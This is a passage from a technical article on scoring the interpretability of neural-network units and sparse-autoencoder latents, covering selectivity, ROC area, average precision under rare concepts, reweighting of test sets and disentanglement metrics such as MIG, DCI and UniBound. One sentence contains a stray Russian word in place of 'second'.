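Across AlexNet's units, mean selectivity and top-image precision had a correlation of only 0.38. The hidden unit with the highest mean selectivity, 0.94, had only 11 images of the relevant class among its top 100. If a unit doesn't activate on most images, its mean activation for images outside the class is close to zero, so a few strong activations within the class are enough to bring the index close to 1. In an artificial example by Gale and colleagues, a unit that responded to a single image out of 1,000 had a perfect mean selectivity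 of 1.

A unit can also have a high mean selectivity for more than one class. In fc7, the average was 0.85 for each unit's best class and 0.83 for its second best. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among its top images.

Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units from newer networks. Other researchers had labelled these units bus detectors because the image regions that activated them overlapped with buses. These units had the opposite fault. One responded to 99% of buses but also to 64% of other images. None had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images, though 58 is still far above chance because buses were only 0.3% of the test images.

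Another way to judge a unit by its strongest responses is to generate images that activate it as much as possible. Volunteers looked at 100 such images per unit. In the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of the volunteers saw a common object for only 3% to 4% of units. When they agreed on an object, it usually didn't match the class of the photo that activated the unit most.

### When the strongest activations matter most

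Scores that ignore the size of activations can also miss a unit that signals a concept rarely but reliably. The unit with 1% of its concept activations far out in the tail has a ROC area and a best balanced accuracy of 0.505, hardly better than chance, even though the concept is almost certainly present whenever the unit reaches an extreme value. Recall at a fixed precision would show this, because a threshold in the tail picks out 1% of the concept inputs with almost no false alarms.

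Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that strong activations deserve the most attention. They trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four latents, they asked another model to rate how well about 1,000 activations matched the latent's description. The strongest activations matched well, and weaker ones matched less well. For a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent, the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

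They suggest several reasons. A weak activation may reflect low confidence or a related idea, the SAE may separate concepts imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. They aren't too concerned, because the largest activations affect the model's behavior most and setting weak activations to zero hardly changes how well the SAE rebuilds the original activations.

The second reason is weak, because rebuilding error depends on squared differences. When the example unit's top activation is 100, setting every activation of 1 to 0 would turn the unit off on five of every six stories that activate it. This would remove only 0.05% of the unit's total squared activation, but two thirds of its Jensen–Shannon divergence.

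A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimates by eye from the published graph that less than 10% of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent's activations fit its name. A typical text that activates the latent was rated "irrelevant". According to the post, this matters for monitoring because an alarm based on a "code error" latent would go off too often at a low threshold and miss errors at a high one.

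### Do weak activations mean the same thing?

For SAE latents, the evidence points to a gradual loss of meaning as activations weaken. *Beyond the Hard Budget* measured class purity in image SAEs in two ways, first by counting every activating image equally and then by weighting each image by its activation. Weighted purity was higher for every SAE tested. These are the results for the standard SAEs that keep 32 latents active per image:

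| Image model | Purity, images counted equally | Purity, weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| ViT | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The paper also suggests that latents lose meaning at low activations partly because of how the SAE is trained. Adding a penalty on weak activations that the SAE would otherwise discard raised both kinds of purity for all three image models. In the example latents, even the ten weakest activating images then tended to show the same concept as the strongest, unlike before. The loss of meaning is therefore not an unavoidable property of the underlying model.

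Tests of written explanations show the same pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that explanations predicted activations much worse on random text than on a mixture of random text and top examples. SAE latents still did better than the alternatives on random text.

In ordinary neurons, by contrast, the most typical meaning need not appear at the highest activations. Haider and colleagues looked at news stories that activated a Llama neuron associated with science and technology. Stories near the middle of its activation range for that topic were about computer chips. Those near the upper end also involved business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, while those near the lower end touched on sports or world news. These are only a few examples from one neuron, though a second neuron, associated with business, showed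 a similar pattern.

Negative activations are important in some neurons. Kong and colleagues set the negative values of certain neurons to zero, which damaged the models' grammar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the extra prediction errors were concentrated on words and marks that structure sentences, such as determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation. Nouns and verbs were not among the most affected. A list of top activating texts would not show this role of the negative activations.

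Checking a unit at several activation levels is therefore safer than checking it only at the top. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests explanations of 1,000 random latents separately on different parts of each latent's activation range. It also helps to state what share of all activations each level contains, as suggested in the forum post. For the example unit with equally common labels, the stories at 10 are all about sports, but they make up only a sixth of the stories that activate it.

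## How rare concepts change the scores

Most of the scores so far give sports stories and other stories equal weight. In ordinary text, though, most concepts are rare. Suppose the example unit keeps both of its conditional distributions while the share of sports stories falls from a half to a tenth and then to a hundredth:

| Score | Base rate 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
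| Best balanced accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon, equal weights (bits) | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.161 | 0.078 | 0.012 |
| Mutual information / label entropy | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Precision when the unit is active | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Average precision | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of activation and label | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
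| Place-cell index (bits per unit of activation) | 0.65 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Best raw accuracy | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.991 |
| Raw accuracy of always answering "absent" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.990 |

The first four scores and KL divergence depend only on the two conditional distributions, so they describe the unit relative to a contrast set. The other scores describe the unit within a population. If 100 of 10,000 stories are about sports, the unit is active on 50 sports stories and 990 others, so an activation is weak evidence of sports even though the unit responds as before.

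*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes the same division for classifiers. It describes the ROC curve as a complete summary in quantities that don't depend on the base rate, but notes that the curve is little help in judging how much to trust a positive result. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that when contrast inputs are plentiful, many false positives may barely change the false-positive rate.

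Scores that ignore the base rate work well for comparing units or models, but only scores that depend on it can support claims about a particular body of text, such as how many false alarms a deployed monitor would raise.

### Dividing mutual information by the label's entropy

The example unit's mutual information falls by a factor of 14, mostly because the label is less uncertain to begin with. Always guessing "not sports" is right 99% of the time, so the label's entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.081 bits. Dividing the mutual information by this entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the unit removes, and that share hardly changes.

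That stability is peculiar to the example unit. The steadier unit from earlier sections, which is active on 80% of sports stories and 10% of others, removes 40% of the uncertainty at a base rate of one half but only 24% at one in a hundred. For a rare concept with base rate π, and as long as the KL divergence is finite,

*I*(*X*;*Y*) ≈ π KL(*P*‖*Q*) and *H*(*Y*) ≈ π log₂(*e*/π)

The steadier unit's ratio therefore shrinks slowly towards zero as the concept gets rarer. The unit provides about 2 bits of evidence per sports story, which counts for less as the prior odds against sports grow. In the example unit, an activation of 10 proves that a story is about sports at any base rate. A tenth of sports stories produce that activation, so the unit's ratio never falls below 0.1. When sports stories are rarer than roughly one in 22,000, the example unit has more mutual information with the label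 than the steadier unit does.

"Normalised mutual information" is ambiguous unless a paper states the divisor. With the entropy of the unit's activation as the divisor instead, the example unit's score would fall from 0.15 to 0.02, and with the average of the two entropies, it would fall from 0.16 to 0.04.

Another way to compare concepts with different base rates is to rank units separately for each concept, as Knauer and Rodner did in their search for grandmother cells. Within each ranking, all units share the concept's base rate, so a common concept gets no advantage over a rare one. But the ranking can still depend on the base rate, as it does for the two units here.

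### Precision, recall and average precision

For a given cutoff, precision is the share of inputs at or above it that contain the concept. Recall is the share of concept inputs that reach it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Average precision summarises all cutoffs, from the highest to the lowest:

AP = Σ_k (*R_k* − *R_(k−1)*) *P_k*

where *R_k* and *P_k* are the recall and precision at the *k*-th cutoff, and *R*₀ is 0. It is the usual estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve. With equal base rates, the example unit has (0.1 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.83) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.68. With one sports story in a hundred, it has (0.1 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.048) + (0.5 × 0.01) = 0.12.

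The lower figure, 0.12, is arguably more impressive. A unit that ranks inputs at random has an average precision equal to the base rate, so 0.68 is 1.4 times chance and 0.12 is 12 times chance. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which matches sentences in ancient languages to known verses, concludes that average precision is comparable only within one test set. Positives made up between 22.8% and 49.7% of its own test sets.

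The baseline for F1 also depends on how common the concept is. Always answering "sports" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the base rate. At a base rate of one half, that is 0.67, higher than the 0.63 from answering "sports" only when the example unit is active. At a base rate of 1%, the constant answer's F1 drops to 0.02. Klotz and colleagues match SAE latents to human annotations by F1, then subtract the score that an untrained SAE gets from the same matching procedure. They introduced this correction because larger SAEs offer more latents to choose from, but it should also remove much of the advantage that common concepts have.

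A change of base rate can reverse the order of two units:

| Score | Example unit, 50% | Steadier unit, 50% | Example unit, 1% | Steadier unit, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.705 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.85 |
| Average precision | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

*Resolving power* (2023) explains that ROC area and average precision can rank two units differently only if their ROC curves cross. When the curves cross, average precision favours the unit that does better at low false-positive rates. The example unit does better there because its activation of 10 has no false positives, while the steadier unit detects more sports stories but also has false positives on a tenth of everything else.

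Researchers often recommend average precision for rare concepts because they believe it focuses on the rare class. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) reviews such claims and finds this one unfounded. Average precision gives more weight to the range where few inputs exceed the cutoff, which the paper argues isn't the same as prioritizing concept inputs. The paper adds that context determines whether a score should depend on the base rate. ROC area has the same probabilistic meaning at any base rate.

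Average precision is also harder to estimate when a small sample contains few positives, as *Resolving power* warns. A sample of 2,000 stories at a base rate of 1% contains about 20 sports stories. There is a 12% chance that none of them reaches 10, and the estimate would then be around 0.02 instead of 0.12.

### Two tests for scores of explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues make the most extensive case against ROC area and differences of means. They wanted to know which scores people can rely on to judge an explanation of a unit, such as "this neuron responds to dogs". They wrote the evaluations from 19 studies as functions of the same two lists: the unit's activation on each input, and whether the concept is present in that input. They then compared 18 metrics with two tests.

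The missing-labels test starts with a unit's correct concept and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half, which is like replacing "pet" with "dog". The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until the number of positive labels doubles, which is like replacing "pet" with "animal". A good metric should give the altered labels a lower score. A metric passes if its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in both tests, on real units and in simulations.

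The real units came from eight settings:

- 1,400 output units of an ImageNet classifier (including units for broader classes) and 2,048 hidden neurons of another
- 365 output units and 512 hidden neurons of a network that classifies scenes
- 112 units trained to detect attributes of birds, and 112 linear probes for the same attributes
- the output units for 500 common tokens in each of two GPT-2 models

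Nobody knows the correct concepts for the hidden neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues assigned each neuron the class that best overlapped with its strongest 0.5% of activations. The simulations used ideal units, which are active exactly when their concept is present, for concepts with frequencies from 49.9% down to 0.01%.

They ran a second kind of evaluation on units whose function is known, mostly output units. They scored every unit-concept pair and again used average precision to measure how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and they averaged the results over ten settings.

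Their terminology can mislead readers because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the concept label as the prediction. Their "recall" is normally called precision, and vice versa. Their "inverse AUC" is the ROC area as defined here, and their "inverse balanced accuracy" is the usual balanced accuracy. The table uses the common names.

| Metric | Drops with missing labels | Drops with extra labels | Known function |
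|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Average precision, label predicts unit | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Average precision, unit predicts label | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.69 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| ROC area | 52.8% | >99.9% | 0.76 |
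| Difference of means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Raw accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

The first five metrics pass. Intersection over union is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one is true. It always ranks explanations in the same order as F1. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer correlation to cosine similarity because adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute units cut cosine similarity's result in the second evaluation from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics didn't change.

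The version of ROC area called AUC, in which the label predicts the unit, fails the test with extra labels. It drops for 95.0% of units when labels are missing but for only 59.2% when there are extra ones. It reaches 0.77 on units of known function.

The results for WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) are inconclusive and depend on a constant, λ. WPMI uses only the inputs that strongly activate the unit. For each of these inputs, it adds the logarithm of the probability that the concept is present, minus λ times the logarithm of the concept's average frequency, so λ controls how strongly the score penalizes common concepts. When labels were added, WPMI never dropped in three of the eight settings, but it dropped for 79% to 100% of units in the other five.

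The usual average precision, in which the unit predicts the label, fails only in the simulation with a concept frequency of 49.9%. Doubling the labels there makes nearly every input positive, so any ranking has an average precision near 1. This failure is an artifact of the test and gives little evidence about rare concepts. The measure's modest score of 0.69 in the second evaluation is a better reason for caution.

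### Why ROC area fails, and whether it should

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. For an ideal unit, removing half the labels lowers F1 by a third, whatever the concept's base rate γ. It lowers the ROC area by γ/(2(2 − γ)), which is 0.17 when half of the inputs contain the concept, 0.0025 when 1% do and 0.00025 when 0.1% do. The drop in ROC area is therefore smaller than the required 0.001 when the concept's base rate is below about 0.4%.

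Results on real units fit this explanation. For bird attributes, each present in at least 5% of images, ROC area dropped for every unit. For ImageNet classes, each making up 0.1% of images, it dropped for only 21% of the classifier's output units. That share depends on how large a drop is required. It rises to 78% with a requirement of 0.0001 and falls to 4% with 0.01, while the share for F1 stays between 93% and 97%. Oikarinen and colleagues respond that no fixed requirement would solve the problem for ROC area, since the drop will always be too small if the concept is rare enough.

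That conclusion is right for choosing between explanations. Suppose a unit ranks 50 images of one dog breed first, 50 images of a second breed next, and 49,900 other images after that. Its ROC area is 1 for the first breed and 0.999 for the second. Average precision separates the two breeds clearly, at 1 and 0.31. The problem gets worse when the candidates include broader classes. Adding 400 broader classes to the 1,000 ImageNet classes reduced the result for differences of means from 0.999 to 0.19, and for ROC area from 0.94 to 0.81. The result for correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A unit for dogs responds about as strongly to terriers as to dogs in general, so the difference of means gives "terrier" almost the same score as the correct label.

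The same insensitivity is correct for a measure of separation. Deleting a random half of the labels leaves the conditional distribution given the concept unchanged. The contrast distribution changes only because the unlabelled concept inputs are added to it. If the concept had a base rate of 0.1%, these inputs make up 0.05% of the contrast set. Two distributions that didn't overlap then overlap by 0.05%, so a separation score should stay close to its maximum. Equal-weight Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test, would also fail the missing-label test for their ideal units, since it drops by only 0.0004 at a frequency of 0.01%. Mutual information divided by label entropy would pass, since it drops by at least 0.12 at every frequency they simulated.

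A score that ignores the base rate can still show that a label is too narrow if the contrast set consists of closely related inputs. Say a unit fires on every sports story and nothing else, sports stories are 1% of the collection, and half of them are about football. The ROC area for "football" is 0.9975 against all other stories but 0.5 against other sports stories, because the unit doesn't distinguish football from other sports.

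Values of the passing metrics can't be compared across concepts or datasets with different base rates. The steadier unit's correlation with the label falls from 0.70 to 0.23 without any change in how it responds. If one model were tested on a balanced dataset and another on natural text, identical units could have very different correlations, but their ROC areas would be the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't guarantee that a metric is good, and that the output units in the second evaluation may differ systematically from hidden ones. Their random changes to the labels seem realistic, because ROC area dropped for 54% of units when they used actual subclasses from the WordNet hierarchy, compared with 52% for random subsets.

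### Top activations plus random inputs

Labelling every input is expensive, so researchers often score an explanation on a small sample that combines random inputs with the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used this method to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The main reason for including the strongest activations, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), is that neurons activate so rarely that a random sample may contain hardly any activity.

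This sampling can turn a poor score into a nearly perfect one. In a collection with 1% sports stories, the example unit's correlation with the label is 0.30. Its activation is 10 on the top 0.1% of stories, all of which are about sports. If we sample 25 of these stories and 25 random ones, the random half usually contains no sports stories. The sample then leaves out the sports stories that fail to activate the unit, and the correlation rises above 0.99.

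The method also often fails to detect labels that are too broad. Suppose an ideal unit fires on 1% of inputs and its label wrongly covers another 1%, so that half of the labelled inputs don't activate the unit. A random sample of 25 inputs includes a wrongly labelled one only about 22% of the time, so the broad label usually gets the same perfect score as the right one. In the simulation by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation on such samples dropped in 22.6% of cases at this frequency and 2.7% at 0.1%. On real units, extra labels lowered it for 60%, compared with 99.9% for correlation on all inputs. Its result on units of known function fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

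*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found signs of this problem in 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that scored at least 0.8. Those scores were based on five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Only 64% of the words and phrases that fit an explanation activated its neuron, and only 50% of those that activated the neuron fit the explanation. The average F1 was 0.56. Its correlation with the original score was −0.1, although a weak correlation is expected when all the scores lie between 0.8 and 1.

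One example is a neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", five random texts have a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. EleutherAI, a research group, warns that random counterexamples become even less useful as SAEs grow and their latents become sparser and more specific.

*SAEBench* still uses similar samples. For each latent, a language model predicts which of 14 sequences activate it: ten random ones, the two that activate it most strongly, and two drawn in proportion to their activation. The score is the model's accuracy. If none of the random sequences activate the latent, a model that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time.

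*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses up to 64 activating and 64 other examples, which removes that baseline but makes activity far more common than in ordinary text. One latent got a detection score of 0.84 with an explanation covering speech attribution, prepositional phrases and "formal contextual markers". If the judge was right on 84% of each half and the latent fires on 1% of ordinary texts, only about 5% of the ordinary texts the judge flagged would activate the latent.

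### Reweighting a balanced test set

That last calculation is an example of reweighting. A balanced test set is often the only practical way to get enough concept inputs, and its results can be converted to another base rate. If a cutoff has recall *R* and a share *F* of contrast inputs reach it, then at base rate π

precision = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*F*]

*The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) uses this relationship to predict the whole precision–recall curve for a new ratio of positives to negatives. The same conversion works for any score if each concept input gets the weight π/π₀ and each contrast input gets (1 − π)/(1 − π₀), where π₀ is the share of concept inputs in the test set. When that share is 50% and the target is 1%, the weights are 0.02 and 1.98. In a test set with 1,000 sports stories and 1,000 others, the example unit is active on 500 of the sports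 stories and 100 of the others. The weighted counts are 10 and 198, which give the correct precision of about 0.05.

The conversion assumes that the contrast inputs are a representative sample of the population's contrast inputs. The first section described a version of the example unit that is active on all weather stories and on no other non-sports topic. If the balanced test set omitted weather, this unit would have no false positives, and its estimated precision would be 1 at every base rate. Contrast sets built from near misses are good for checking whether a label is too broad, but reweighting them exaggerates how often the unit is active on ordinary text without the concept.

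A base rate of 1% also magnifies small errors in *F*, since each contrast input now counts 99 times as much as a concept input. If none of 1,000 contrast stories reaches an activation of 10, the true share that would reach it could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. The precision of a cutoff of 10 could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that samples chosen by activation can also be corrected if the probability of choosing each input is known. If 25 stories come from the top 0.1% and 25 from the rest, each story from the rest has to count 999 times as much as each one from the top. The estimate would then be very noisy, because it would depend almost entirely on 25 random stories, most likely none of them about sports.

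In a follow-up, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues first use an image model that needs little compute to estimate which images contain the concept. They then sample images in proportion to each one's likely contribution to the correlation, have people label them, and weight each label by the inverse of its image's chance of selection. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

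The follow-up also deals with wrong labels, which can ruin even the scores that shouldn't depend on the base rate. Its crowd workers mislabeled about 13% of images. Suppose a unit matches a concept perfectly and the concept is present in 10 of 10,000 images. At that error rate, a single rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. The unit's ROC area would fall from 1 to 0.503, compared with 0.87 if the concept were present in half the images. The follow-up used Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with the image model's guess, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

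Finally, reweighting assumes that the two conditional distributions stay the same when the base rate changes. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested a related assumption by measuring how each neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, responds to elements of Python such as the `for` loop. The study drew each prompt's variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring code at the rates found in a large collection of Python files, and logged every draw. Wilam could therefore reweight the results to other proportions of these surroundings without running the model again. This reweighting changed the neurons' responses by a median of 2.34 times the difference between two independent draws of the surroundings. The distribution given a concept thus depends on what else the inputs contain, and a population with fewer `for` loops may well use them in different surroundings.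 If a test set records those surroundings, researchers can adjust for them along with the base rate.

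## From single units to a whole representation

Every score so far describes one unit and one concept. A layer of 16,000 latents tested on 14 topics has 224,000 such scores, and researchers have to combine them before they can claim that one layer or SAE separates concepts better than another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained over 14,000 image models to compare ways of doing this. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they first fill a table with a score for every unit and concept, then apply a rule that reduces the table to one number. They argue that the choice of rule affects what "disentangled" means more than the choice of score does.

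### The mutual information gap

Suppose half of all stories are about sports, half contain an interview, and the two concepts are independent. A layer has three units. The example unit and the steadier unit from earlier sections respond only to sports. The third, a mixed unit, is active exactly when a story is about sports and contains an interview. The table gives each unit's mutual information with each label. Both labels have an entropy of 1 bit, so each value is also a fraction of the label's entropy.

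| Concept | Example unit | Steadier unit | Mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Interview | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each concept, it subtracts the second-highest score from the highest:

MIG = (1/*K*) Σ_k [*I*(*X*_a;*Y_k*) − *I*(*X*_b;*Y_k*)] / *H*(*Y_k*)

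Here *K* is the number of concepts, and *X*_a and *X*_b are the units with the most and second-most information about concept *k*. The gap is 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09 for sports and 0.31 − 0 = 0.31 for interviews, so the MIG is 0.20.

Averaging only the best scores would give 0.35. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best score for two reasons. If a layer mixes its concepts across units, several units will each contain some information about the same concept, so the gap between the best and second-best scores will be small. And if one unit already represents a concept reliably, they see no need for another to carry the same information.

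The MIG uses only two units per concept. Raising the example unit's score for sports from 0.16 to 0.31 would leave the MIG at 0.20, although the concept would be spread more widely across units.

The MIG also doesn't measure what else the best unit responds to. If one unit has a different activation for each of the four combinations of sports and interview, and all other units in the layer are silent, that unit scores 1 for both concepts and the runner-up scores 0. The MIG is then a perfect 1, even though a single unit represents both concepts. *FAVAE* (2019), a study of disentanglement in sequences, encountered this problem in training when a strong penalty gathered all the information in one unit and the MIG became large. The study excluded such cases from its experiments.

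### Comparing units or comparing concepts

The MIG measures compactness, because it compares units for each concept. To measure modularity, a rule has to compare concepts for each unit. InfoC and InfoM, the two scores Hsu and colleagues computed with the KSG estimator, do one each. InfoM divides each unit's highest score by the sum of its scores, averages these ratios over units, and rescales the average *r*:

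InfoM = (*r* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

The ratios are 1 for the two sports units and 0.5 for the mixed unit. Their average is 0.83, so InfoM is 0.67. InfoC applies the same calculation to each concept across units. Hsu and colleagues prefer a ratio to a gap because a ratio takes every entry into account. If the example unit's score for sports rose to 0.31, InfoC would fall from 0.59 to 0.54.

The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced, start from a different table. A probe predicts each concept from all the units together, and the table records how much the probe relies on each unit. Carbonneau and colleagues describe two common versions. One uses the sizes of the weights in a lasso, a linear probe trained with a penalty that pushes weights to zero. The other uses a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The three scores are:

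- **Disentanglement** measures modularity. If *p_jk* is the share of unit *j*'s importance that belongs to concept *k*, the unit scores 1 + Σ_k *p_jk* log_K *p_jk*. This is 1 if the unit matters for one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. The average over units gives important units more weight.
- **Completeness** measures compactness, with the same formula applied to each concept's importance across units.
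- **Informativeness** is based on the probe's prediction error.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced the SAP score (separated attribute predictability). It also takes the gap between the top two units, but it measures how well each unit alone predicts the concept. For continuous concepts, this measure is the *R*² of a linear regression, and for categories it is the accuracy of a simple classifier, such as a cutoff. With balanced accuracy and a yes-or-no concept, the gap can't exceed 0.5, because even a useless unit scores 0.5.

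The three units in the example get quite different results. The DCI rows use mutual information in place of probe importance. Locatello and colleagues also tested this kind of substitution.

| Score | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | units, for each concept | 0.20 |
| SAP, from balanced accuracy | units, for each concept | 0.18 |
| InfoC | units, for each concept | 0.59 |
| DCI completeness | units, for each concept | 0.53 |
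| InfoM | concepts, for each unit | 0.67 |
| DCI disentanglement | concepts, for each unit | 0.47 |

InfoM and DCI disentanglement differ partly because InfoM weights every unit equally, while DCI weights each unit by the sum of its scores, which gives the mixed unit more than half of the total weight.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives cases where these rules go wrong. In one, each of 11 units has an importance of 0.8 for its own concept and 0.02 for each of the ten others. The DCI disentanglement score is only 0.6, because the many small importances together add a lot of entropy. InfoM would be 0.78 here. In another case, one unit has importances of 1 and 0 for two concepts, and a second unit has 0.01 and 0.09. The second concept is barely represented, but the score is still 0.957 because the второй unit gets little weight. Informativeness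 should reveal that problem, which is a good reason to report all three scores.

SAP's weak point is its use of linear regression. If each unit is the 15th power of its own concept's value, every concept can be recovered exactly from one unit, but SAP is 0.32. SAP can also miss a unit that mixes concepts nonlinearly. For a layer with one unit for each of two concepts and a third that adds their 25th powers, Sepliarskaia and colleagues report a SAP of 0.98. Direct calculation gives about 0.90, which is still high.

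### Duplicate units and joint codes

Suppose two units both fire on every sports story and on nothing else. Each has 1 bit of information about the label, so the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. A layer with no information about sports also has a gap of 0. A low MIG therefore doesn't show that a layer fails to separate a concept.

Carbonneau and colleagues used simulated units to test duplicates. They also tested encoding an angle by its sine and cosine, which is preferable in many applications because a single number would jump from 360 degrees back to 0.

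| Encoding of each factor | MIG | SAP | DCI completeness, random forest | DCI completeness, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Four identical units | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sine and cosine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Only the random forest version distinguishes two copies from four. One copy is enough for the lasso's predictions, so its penalty discards the others and the concept looks perfectly compact. The paper that introduced SAP says that duplicates can lower the score of a well-disentangled model, and suggests grouping correlated units before computing the score.

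Whether duplicates are a fault depends on the purpose. Either copy detects the concept perfectly, but someone who wants to remove the concept has to find both. Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more important than compactness, since many useful concepts, such as a speaker's identity, need more than one number.

Two units can represent a concept perfectly together even if each is useless alone. For example, unit A might be active on a random half of stories, while unit B matches A except on sports stories, where it does the opposite. The units then differ only on sports stories, but each one alone is active on about half of the sports stories and half of the others.

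| | A silent, B silent | A silent, B active | A active, B silent | A active, B active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports stories | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other stories | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a story is about sports if and only if exactly one of two units is active, a relation called exclusive or, and each unit is active on half of the sports stories and half of the others. Each unit's activity then has the same distribution for both kinds of story, so its KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence, mutual information, Wasserstein distance and d′ are all 0, and its ROC area is 0.5. Together, the two units provide the full 1 bit of information about whether a story is about sports.

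A search that scores units one at a time can't find this pair. A linear probe trained on log-loss does no better than guessing, but an MLP can learn the rule. If a nonlinear probe does much better on a layer than a linear one, the layer may contain concepts encoded this way.

### What the gap counts

Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, separate these cases by dividing the information that two units have about a label *Y* into four parts that can't be negative:

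*I*(*Y*;*X*₁,*X*₂) = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + *R* + *C*

*U*₁ is the unique information that only the first unit has, and *U*₂ is the unique information that only the second has. *R* is redundant information, which both have, and *C* is complementary information, which is available only from both together. The information in the first unit is *I*(*Y*;*X*₁) = *U*₁ + *R*, and the information in the second is *I*(*Y*;*X*₂) = *U*₂ + *R*.

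| Pair of units | *U*₁ | *U*₂ | *R* | *C* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector and an unrelated unit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical perfect detectors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about how to define the four parts in general, but the equations leave no other values in these three cases.

Subtracting one unit's information from the other's cancels *R* and leaves *U*₁ − *U*₂, so the gap is at most the best unit's unique information compared with the runner-up. It can still exceed the best unit's unique information compared with the rest of the layer. For example, suppose a layer contains a perfect sports detector and the 400 weak units from the section on probes. The runner-up has only 0.007 bits, so the gap is 0.99, but the weak units together have 0.91 bits, so nearly all the information the detector provides is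 also available from them.

Tokui and Sato's own score, UniBound, compares the best unit with all the other units jointly:

UniBound = (1/*K*) Σ_k max_j [*I*(*X_j*;*Y_k*) − *I*(*X*_rest;*Y_k*)]₊ / *H*(*Y_k*)

The subscript + means that negative differences count as 0. For the layer with 400 weak units, UniBound is 0.09.

To test the scores, Tokui and Sato added noisy mixtures of the existing units to a representation. In a calculation with five factors, the MIG kept about 90% of its original value however strong the mixtures became, while UniBound fell to 0. The scores also differed for models trained on simple images of shapes. Models trained with FactorVAE, a method that penalises dependence between units, had a higher MIG than those trained with an older method but a low UniBound. They represented factors redundantly across many units. Models trained with another method, β-TCVAE, encoded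 the orientation of the shapes in complementary form.

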